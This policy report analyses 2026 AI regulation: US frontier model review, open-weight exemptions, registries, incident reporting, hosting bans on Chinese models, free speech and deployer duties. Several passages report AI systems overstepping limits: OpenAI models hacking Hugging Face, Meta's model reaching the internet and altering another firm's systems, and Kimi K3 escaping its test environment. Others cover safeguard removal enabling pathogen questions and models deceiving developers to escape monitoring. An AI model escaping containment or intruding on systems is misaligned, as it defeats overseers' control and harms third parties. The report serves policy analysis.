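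Officials finished a more detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Axios's *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on White House meetings, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly. During the review, the developer would restrict its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare.

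Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and explains why in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration approved, in July. No published rule required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what could happen to a developer that displeased the government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the order an involuntary licensing system.

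This account fits the two best-known cases. It is harder to know how the review works for other models because the public cannot see which ones the government has examined or whether any developer has refused to take part. The word "licensing" is too generous in one respect, since applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and challenge a refusal, whereas here the test is classified and the framework is unpublished. According to Just Security, a law and security journal, the administration also could not lawfully have created a formal licensing system without authority from an existing or new statute.

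Conner accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to unchecked power. A president could approve one company's model and delay a competitor's without explaining why, or give a political ally early access. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS worries about nearly the opposite, that a truly voluntary system would leave national security to the goodwill of a few companies. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal could address both concerns.

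### Should open-weight models be exempt?

The framework excludes open-weight models, though reports differ on which ones. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for models made by US companies, while Axios reports that the exemption covers open models in general. Sources told the Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026) that the government could add open models later.

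Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that users can fine-tune a published model and combine it with tools in thousands of ways, so a federal test of the original could become obsolete within days. The test could still lead users to think the government had approved the model. Mandatory testing would also burden small American developers more than large ones and help Chinese competitors, he says. He would concentrate testing on working systems, because a model on a hosting site can do nothing until someone connects it to accounts, networks and other tools.

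In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) takes the opposing view that any reason to test a closed model applies equally to an open one. During a security test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version from the testing its predecessor should face merely because its weights will be public. MacCarthy also notes that people can remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them.

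Oktenli is right that one test cannot certify every later variant. But reviewers can test a model with its safeguards disabled, which gives a rough minimum for what a determined user could do with it. Before release, the developer can still respond to alarming results by not publishing the model. The developer of a hosted model can also close a suspicious account later. This weakens MacCarthy's comparison of removed safeguards but strengthens the case for reviewing open models first.

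A mandatory review would also face a legal obstacle. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### Registering frontier models

A government could ask developers to identify their models without first deciding which are dangerous. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of frontier models. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) develops the plan further. A developer wanting to offer a frontier model in a country would have to disclose its size, training compute, data sources, test results and known risks, but the model would not have to pass any test. Developers would give this information to the government in confidence, so that officials could learn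 about the technology and judge whether it needed further rules.

Hadfield would also require business customers to check that a model is registered, much as employers must check that a job applicant has permission to work, and would penalize customers who failed to check. Developers would then have a commercial reason to register, and foreign companies would have to register to sell in the country. If officials found a serious danger, they could suspend the model's registration, and customers would have to stop using it.

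Such a switch could work well for hosted models. A customer's software might check the registry each time it sent a request through the API, although someone would have to build a reliable way to do this. But a business that runs downloaded weights on its own machines might never contact the developer or the registry. Hadfield leaves open whether purely internal use should require a check, partly on the grounds that open-weight models were too small to count as frontier models. MacCarthy notes that American companies now widely use highly capable open models from China, which makes that argument harder to rely on.

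The EU's notification duty resembles registration, but it does not require customers to check a model's status. The US has no registry specifically for AI models, while China registers algorithms and chatbots. Registration would be cheaper than a full safety review, but disclosure alone prevents no harm. The value of registration depends on whether officials can understand the filings and have the legal power to act on them.

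### Would the law have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in?

Regulators can use reporting rules to learn about failures that testing missed. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by unreleased OpenAI models is a useful test of whether those rules cover the right events. For an internal evaluation, OpenAI had weakened some of the models' refusals to help with hacking. The Daily Signal reported that Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions by two models between July 9 and July 13.

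The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Published accounts of the break-in describe no injury, and Hugging Face's engineers could presumably restore its systems, so the disruption was probably not irreversible. If the models had accessed personal data, that might have breached fundamental rights, which in the EU include data protection. Otherwise the answer would depend on whether breaking into a company's servers seriously harms its property, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about that.

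The duty may also not have applied to these models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release, but the Commission expects providers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. The EU's voluntary code of practice fits the event better, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories five days to report them. OpenAI has signed the code, but a company that has not could rely on the Act's narrower wording.

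California's definition has a similar weakness. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold for damage is over $1 billion. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A duty to report the Hugging Face break-in might therefore depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI or simply found a way out.

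California gives developers 15 days to file most incident reports. Illinois gives them 72 hours, or 24 where there may be an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. A shorter deadline has no effect on events that developers don't have to report.

A better rule might require a report whenever a model gains access to an outside organisation's systems without permission, whatever the damage. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in and the incident involving Meta's model. It would not cover a case MacCarthy describes in which Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, escaped its test environment but did not enter anyone else's site. Regulators might also want reports of such near misses, but with a longer deadline, so that urgent reports were not lost among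 minor ones.

Regulators also need a way to check what a developer tells them. Mackenzie Arnold of the research group LawAI has called for mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate serious incidents. Hugging Face had the engineers to analyse the attack and publish its own account, but a small business might never learn that the intruder was an AI model.

### What developer duties cannot reach

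Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If the AI Office ordered a provider to withdraw an open-weight model, the provider could do little more than remove its own page and stop offering the model in the EU.

Developer duties also depend on whether a regulator can enforce them. The EU or a US state can fine a foreign company that has assets or customers there, and can threaten to bar it from the market. That threat has little effect on a developer that gives its model weights away and earns nothing there.

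These duties also do not cover what customers connect to a model. An integrator decides whether the model gets a password to a hospital's network, and the hospital knows which machines must never stop.

Andrew Yoon, research director at the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model how someone could make poliovirus to start a pandemic. Someone had removed the model's safeguards, and it answered. A law could require the original developer to test the model and train it to refuse such requests, but someone else could still remove the safeguards after the developer had fully complied. That person may be anonymous or abroad, but a site that offers the altered copy for download is usually easier to find.

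## What can the law require of those who host and distribute models?

Most people who use a model made or altered by someone else get it from a hosting site, a cloud company or an app store. These distributors usually have a name, an address and a bank account. The law can require them to keep records of the models they offer, check models before offering them, or stop offering them.

### What distributors can see and switch off

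A distributor's control over a model depends mainly on whether it hands over a file or runs the model itself.

| Form of distribution | Example | What the operator can see | What the operator can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosting site | Hugging Face | The files, their description, the uploader's account, the number of downloads | New downloads from its own site |
| Cloud model catalogue | Amazon Bedrock | Who pays, how much they use and, where contracts allow, what they ask | All use of the model on its servers, or use by one customer |
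| App store | Apple's App Store | The app, its description and its developer's account | New installations, and updates through the store |
| Peer-to-peer sharing | BitTorrent | No operator; outsiders can see some network addresses | Nothing centrally |

A cloud catalogue has the most control, because customers depend on its servers for every request. An app store can learn only a limited amount from reviewing an AI app, because many of these apps only pass messages to a model on a remote server, and the developer can switch models after the store has approved the app.

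Peer-to-peer software lets users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. The French developer Mistral published its first model this way in 2023. A court could order a website to remove its link to such a file, but people who already had the link could go on sharing it.

Some companies combine these roles. Hugging Face stores files for download and also lets visitors run some models on partner companies' servers. A law that gave every "platform" the same duties would therefore require too much of a site that only stores files, or too little of a company that runs the model.

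### Possible duties, from light to heavy

The lightest duty is to label models and keep records. A host could require uploaders to state who made a model, which earlier model it came from and what tests it has passed. The host could store the answers with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model file. Identical files produce the same code, but changing a single weight changes the code.

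Records of a model's origin help investigators trace a harmful model and warn its users, though they do not prevent downloads. In a joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A dishonest uploader could also name the wrong parent model in the record, and the host would often be unable to tell.

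Removal on notice takes more work, because someone has to judge each complaint. The decision is easy if the model was made to produce nude images of a named actress, but a complaint that a chemistry model can provide too much information about toxins would require expert testing. A host that risks a fine for leaving a model up, but nothing for taking it down, will tend to remove whatever anyone complains about. Lawmakers can reduce this tendency by requiring complainants to give reasons and letting uploaders appeal.

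Screening every model before listing it would take much more work. Suppose a site receives 3,000 uploads a day and a reviewer spends half an hour on each (both figures are invented). That would take 1,500 hours a day, or about 190 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Software can scan files for malicious code with little effort, as Hugging Face already does. But testing for dangerous abilities means running the model, and half an hour would not be enough for a capable one. A more realistic duty would cover only the largest or most downloaded models.

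Age or identity checks burden users as well as hosts. Hugging Face already lets developers make people request access to a model before downloading it, but one approved person can post the files elsewhere. The same check is more useful in a cloud catalogue, where the company can link later misuse to a customer and close the account. The check also creates a record of who uses which model, and a careless company could leak that record or a government could demand it.

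The heaviest duty is a ban on hosting any model that the government has not approved. Lighter duties let a model stay up unless someone finds a problem, but under this ban every student project would need approval, or at least an exemption, before anyone could publish it. Approval also takes time, and a developer that changes its model every week might need a new approval for each change.

### Existing duties in the EU and China

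The EU AI Act gives importers and distributors duties only for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Once those rules apply, an importer must confirm that the provider has assessed the system, prepared its documentation and added the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU requirements. A distributor makes a shorter check of the mark, the provider's declaration and the instructions. Both must hold back a system if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. A distributor that has already supplied such a system must have it corrected, withdrawn or recalled.

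These duties suit a company that resells finished software, but they are a poor fit for a site that stores free model weights. The Act's definition of a distributor covers only those who supply AI systems, whose risk category depends on their intended use. A site that offered a complete hiring tool might therefore be a distributor, but it probably would not be one if it offered only the model inside the tool. Charging nothing does not by itself exempt a site, because under the Act a free product can count as supplied if the supplier is acting commercially.

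The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online intermediaries, fits hosting sites better. A hosting service must let people report illegal content and deal with the reports promptly. If it learns of illegal content and does not act quickly, it can lose its protection from liability. EU governments may not impose a general duty on hosts to monitor everything that users store. When someone reports a model, the host still has to decide whether the model itself is illegal, which is difficult where the law forbids only the images that people make with it.

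China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require AI services to mark the text, images, audio and video they generate. Before listing an app, a store must ask the developer whether the app generates such content and, if so, check the developer's materials on labelling. This adds little work, since stores already review apps and can refuse to list them. But stores check only the labelling arrangements, and the duty does not extend to sites that host only model weights.

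### What hosts and app stores have removed

The best evidence on how removal works comes from tools for making sexual images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt at Oxford, counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating identifiable people. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded the models nearly 15 million times, and 96% of them imitated women. Making such a model took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on an ordinary computer.

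Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from its card payment processors. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. If the counts of removed and copied models are roughly comparable, about one in seven reappeared on a large public site within weeks. Others probably survived in private collections. The ban made the models harder to find, which matters for a teenager acting on impulse, but a committed user could still get them.

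App stores have a mixed record too. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Both companies already prohibited such apps. After the group sent them its findings, Apple removed 28 and Google suspended several. The stores' own screening had missed apps that a small outside group found by searching, but the stores acted within days of a specific complaint. This supports giving researchers and victims an effective way to report tools, and penalising stores that ignore their reports. In the US, a law in force since May 2026 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request, but it doesn't cover the tools used to make such images.

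### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

In the US, the argument about distributors has mostly been about open-weight models from China. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face.

The Trump administration considered several restrictions on Chinese AI in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department discussed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. The White House considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared harm to innovation stopped both ideas.

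Such a liability rule could easily have had the effect of a ban. The House investigation found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If so, no host could honestly guarantee that these models were secure, and a cautious company would stop offering them. A narrower rule could make hosts liable only if they skipped specified tests or ignored a known flaw. Companies could meet that standard and would have a reason to test.

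The proposals returned after July 16, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable on an industrial scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times, adds that officials discussed barring US cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models.

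On July 24, technology companies including Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by August 3. The signatories accepted that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued against prohibition on the grounds that open models lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give defenders tools comparable to those attackers use. They also wanted the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from the unlawful copying of closed models.

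Google and OpenAI signed, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an Anthropic post that the company had never supported a ban on open-weight models. He argued that barring American businesses from using these models would not stop terrorists or hackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

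Amodei also doubted that wide access to models always helps defenders more than attackers. With a sufficiently capable model, someone might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The signatories' argument is weaker for biology than for cybersecurity, where most of their examples come from and where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws.

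Critics still thought Anthropic's position came close to a ban. The full title of Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes these models good. The criticism has some merit. A rule against releasing models that fail a test bans those models, and open models are more likely to fail because testers cannot count on safeguards that users can remove. But the result would depend on what each model can do, so harmless models would remain available.

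Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when open models spread. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and would gain if cheap competitors disappeared. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of asking the government to eliminate their competition. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's signature and Anthropic's stated position. These interests are a reason to check each company's claims, but they do not make the claims false.

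After the industry's protests, the administration shelved the bans and turned to making American models more competitive. Its August framework for reviewing new models does not restrict open models after their release, Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models. By mid-October, the Commerce Department had not made the Entity List additions that the industry feared, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The department's November rule, which Dille describes in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026), covers access to chips, not the hosting of models.

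Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. A defence law passed in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek from its systems within 30 days. Zhou describes two further proposals, neither of which was law in mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from those companies' models.

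Purchasing rules can affect distributors that the law does not directly regulate. A software company that sells to both the Pentagon and private customers may find it cheaper to drop a Chinese model altogether than to maintain two versions of its product. If enough companies do this, cloud providers will have less reason to offer the model.

### Would a hosting ban work?

A hosting ban could keep a model out of much ordinary business use even though the files would remain available. Companies have lawyers, auditors and insurers, and few would build a product on a model that every reputable supplier had dropped. The House investigators could ask Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere for documents about the Chinese models they used, which they could not do with an anonymous downloader.

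But a ban that covered only hosts would leave a large gap, because a company could download the files from a foreign site and run the model itself. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that running a model in-house makes most financial sense for organisations with heavy, steady use. A small business that wanted a few thousand answers a month would therefore lose access, while a large one could buy the hardware and keep using the model. To close that gap, lawmakers would have to restrict business use as well as hosting.

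A poorly drafted ban on hosting Chinese models could increase one of the risks it was meant to reduce, that customers' data ends up with Chinese companies. When an American cloud company runs a Chinese model, the customer's data can stay in an American data centre. If the law stopped American hosting but left the Chinese developer Moonshot's own service available, some customers would send their data to Moonshot instead.

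Earlier US restrictions on foreign software also had an advantage that a ban on weights would lack, because the software needed continuing support from its maker. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and cut off its updates. Existing customers could legally keep the program, but it soon became less useful because it could not recognise new viruses. TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, likewise depends on its servers. A downloaded model works without updates or a connection to its maker, although newer models will eventually surpass it.

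How easily an individual could get around a ban depends on the model's size. Many small models run on a laptop. Beam, an American open-weight model released in October 2026, has 501 billion weights according to Zhou, so it takes up 501 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Running it would require at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or four if software compressed each weight to half a byte. Someone without those chips would have to rent them, so a compute provider could still notice or refuse the customer. A determined group with some money could manage, particularly if it rented abroad.

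Adding a developer to the Entity List would do less than a hosting ban. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) explains that a listing limits what Americans may export to a company but does not stop them from downloading what it has published. The Chinese developer Zhipu was already on the list when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model to respond to the July break-in by OpenAI's models (Udinmwen, 2026, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*).

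The case for a hosting ban therefore depends on the harm. If lawmakers worry that hospitals and banks will become dependent on a foreign supplier, a ban aimed at legitimate businesses reaches the right people. It is a weak defence against hackers, because an attacker willing to break into a bank would not be deterred by a rule against downloading a model. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an attacker broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The same report estimates that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power.

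A ban also harms those who obey it. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says led to higher prices.

### Are model weights protected speech?

An American hosting ban would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission to publish. If model weights are speech, a ban on hosting unapproved models would be a prior restraint.

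*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Programmers read source code to learn one another's ideas, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. An article in Lawfare instead treats a language model as pure speech, because developers make it from human expression in order to model expression. Under that view, a restriction would have to meet the most demanding constitutional test.

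A related dispute is whether the First Amendment protects what models produce. Law professor Alexander Tsesis points out that a language model lacks the consciousness of a human speaker (summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech*, 2026). Barthold replies in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Constitution also protects the right to receive information, whatever its source, and that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and design safeguards. The right to receive information could help users challenge a hosting ban even if a court decided that the model itself is not a speaker.

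The law might protect publication without treating the weights themselves as speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they still describe limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Given this uncertainty, Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech.

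In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban, and bear the burden of proof. A licensing office for models could work the same way, with a published deadline and release allowed if the office missed it. The government would lose some speed and secrecy, but officials would find it harder to delay a model because they disliked its developer. A court can't undo a release, however, so the law would need a way to pause publication of the most dangerous models while a judge considered the evidence.

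The TikTok case shows that the government can sometimes restrict distribution even when speech is involved. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that penalised app stores and hosting companies for distributing the app while a Chinese company controlled it. The justices relied mainly on the risk that China would collect data about 170 million American users. That reasoning fits a chatbot app that sends conversations to China, but it applies less well to a model file, which can run in the United States without sending data anywhere.

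The choice of statute also matters. The president can block many foreign transactions under an emergency-powers law, but the law exempts informational materials. Stout notes that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of earlier TikTok restrictions in 2020. Stout expects limits on services and transactions to fare better in court than a ban on a free file. If so, a rule for cloud catalogues, which sell a service, would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one for sites that only offer downloads.

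### Who controls a downloaded model?

A hosting ban in one country can affect users in many others. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether governments could implement a ban on open-weight models and what it would mean for digital sovereignty (a country's ability to control the technology it relies on). If the US government ordered Hugging Face, an American company, to remove a Chinese model, a hospital in Kenya or a ministry in Malaysia could lose its usual source for the model without any say in the decision.

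*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) explains that open weights appeal to such countries because they can keep the files permanently, so neither Washington nor Beijing can switch the model off. Southeast Asia's main regional models use both American and Chinese base models, partly to avoid depending on either country. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* extends the argument to individuals and presents open-weight models as a tool for activists against authoritarian governments.

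Sharma replies that having the weights gives a country control over only one part of the technology. The country may still need foreign chips, cloud services and engineers trained on one company's tools. It may also depend on the next version of the model, which the developer can withhold. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 consisted of DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

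Developers can also limit hosting through their licences. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with its developer, Moonshot. A cloud company that ignored this requirement might face a lawsuit, while a person with a private copy would probably go unnoticed. A licence like this therefore affects roughly the same people as a hosting ban, except that the developer chooses the terms.

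The House investigators fear that American businesses will become dependent too. They compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress is paying about $5 billion to remove from rural telephone networks. Sharma thinks the comparison is wrong for the model files, since nobody can remove them the way they can remove radios, but right about the wider dependence on a supplier. A ministry that could switch to an American model within a few months is not yet dependent, and neither is a business that keeps its data and tests separate from the model, so that it can install a replacement and check whether it works as well.

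## What can the law require of businesses that put AI to use?

Rules on hosting affect which models a business can obtain, but not what it does with them. The same open-weight model might summarise meetings at one company and reject job applicants at another. The integrator that builds the product and the deployer that uses it know its purpose, whom it affects and what other software the model can control.

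Businesses that use AI lack much of what the developer knows. An employer that buys a hiring tool usually can't inspect the model's weights or training data, and may have no one on staff who could test it. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a regulated business, such as a bank, may be unaware of a risk in the AI it uses. The supplier may keep the risk secret for commercial reasons, the supplier may not have noticed it, or the risk may appear only when components from different suppliers work together, so nobody could have warned the bank beforehand.

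A law can reasonably require an employer to monitor how a hiring tool treats applicants, but not to certify the model the tool uses. It can also require suppliers to pass on what they know, as the EU AI Act does with developers of general-purpose models. But in *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that a developer could report strong overall performance and add only vague warnings. The company building the model into a product would have few ways to demand more detail.

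### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

Most of the EU AI Act's duties on AI systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk. Some of these systems are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The rest are for use in eight listed areas, including education, employment and law enforcement.

A software company that sells a high-risk hiring tool is its provider. It must manage the tool's risks throughout its life, make it suitably accurate and secure, and write instructions for employers. The employer, as deployer, must:

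- follow those instructions
- assign people with the right training and authority to oversee the tool
- make sure that any data it enters are relevant and representative
- monitor the tool, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears dangerous
- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell its workers before using such a tool on them, and tell applicants that it helps to make decisions about them

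Some deployers must also assess the system's likely effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe whom it will affect, how it could harm those people and what staff will do if it goes wrong. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to make this assessment.

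Human oversight can easily become a formality. A recruiter who has four hours to check a tool's assessments of 300 applications has 48 seconds for each. Reed and colleagues warn that people in this position may stop using their own judgement and approve whatever the AI suggests. Training and authority will not prevent this unless the employer also allows enough time.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives a committee time to finish technical standards. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the Act.

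| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans on certain AI practices; a duty on providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI |
| August 2, 2026 | Duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to disclose deepfakes |
| December 2, 2026 | Further bans; a duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
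| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for systems in the eight listed areas |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Employers in the EU can use AI hiring tools for another year without following the EU AI Act's rules on oversight and logs, which have been postponed. They must still obey data protection and discrimination law. The postponement does not cover the duties on chatbots and deepfakes, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

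### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess and manage risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts how industry objected and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, effective January 1, 2027, that mainly requires notices, explanations and human review.

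The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. For example, a landlord who uses a scoring tool to choose tenants must tell applicants about it in advance. A prominent notice beside the application form is enough. If the landlord rejects someone, the landlord must explain the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong information and have a person reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and have the authority to overturn the result.

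The tool's developer must tell the landlord what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, and where it is known to fail. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), proposed in August, would place a similar duty on integrators. An integrator that builds someone else's decision tool into its own product would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documents and pass them on. Those documents may not exist for a general-purpose model, because the statute requires them only from a developer that marketed, configured or licensed its technology for such decisions.

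Which tools a law covers depends largely on what counts as influencing a decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's law with California's rules, which take effect on the same day. California's rules cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human judgement, and they exempt many smaller businesses. Colorado's law covers tools that merely guide or assist a decision, and it has no exemption for small firms.

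For example, a recruiter might look at a tool's ranking, read every application and reject the candidate ranked last. California's rules would probably not apply. Colorado's October draft would presume that the ranking influenced the decision, because the recruiter saw the ranking and the decision matched it. The employer could rebut that presumption by showing that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial other information.

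Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the presumption penalises accuracy, because a careful reviewer will often agree with a good tool. Such agreement is common, but the employer has the evidence. Without the presumption, a rejected applicant would have to show what the recruiter was thinking.

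The statutory duties start in January even if the state has not finished its rules, according to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026). Enforcement may start later because a court order in xAI's case stops the attorney general from acting on violations that occur before the court rules on a request to block the law, or within 14 days after that ruling. The order also covers the replacement law. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, but applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law.

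### Using existing sector regulators

Governments can also leave AI to the agencies that already supervise banks, insurers and hospitals, as Colorado partly does. Insurers covered by the state's earlier rules on algorithms generally count as complying with the new law. Lenders can use the notices that federal credit law already requires, if these contain the information the new law requires. Most healthcare organisations are exempt from the main duties, except when they hire staff.

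*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticizes the law for exempting many likely users of these tools. How much the exemptions matter depends on what the other laws covering those users require. The insurance rules deal with algorithms directly, but HIPAA, the federal health law that defines Colorado's healthcare exemption, is largely about the privacy of medical records. If a hospital uses AI to decide who gets a treatment, Colorado's law entitles patients to a general notice about the hospital's technology, but not to an explanation of their own case.

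A sector regulator knows the business and usually has powers to inspect it. UK financial regulation also makes named senior managers responsible for parts of their firm's work. Even so, a 2026 review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Reed and colleagues, warned that regulators may struggle to identify who is responsible for a decision a firm has delegated to AI.

### Why AI agents are harder to regulate

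An AI agent pursues a goal by planning its own steps and using tools, such as a browser or a payment account. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. At first it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to anyone who asked. Months later, with better models and a second agent as its "CEO", it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then moved to the Wall Street Journal, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

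The difference between the two offices illustrates that an agent's risks come from the combination of the model, its tools, its permissions and the people it deals with. One vending machine is weak evidence about agents in general, and newer models may be harder to fool, but better models will not remove this problem. With 20 optional tools, an integrator could make over a million different selections (2^20), even before deciding what the agent may do with each tool, and no developer could test them all. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that managing these risks has to continue after deployment.

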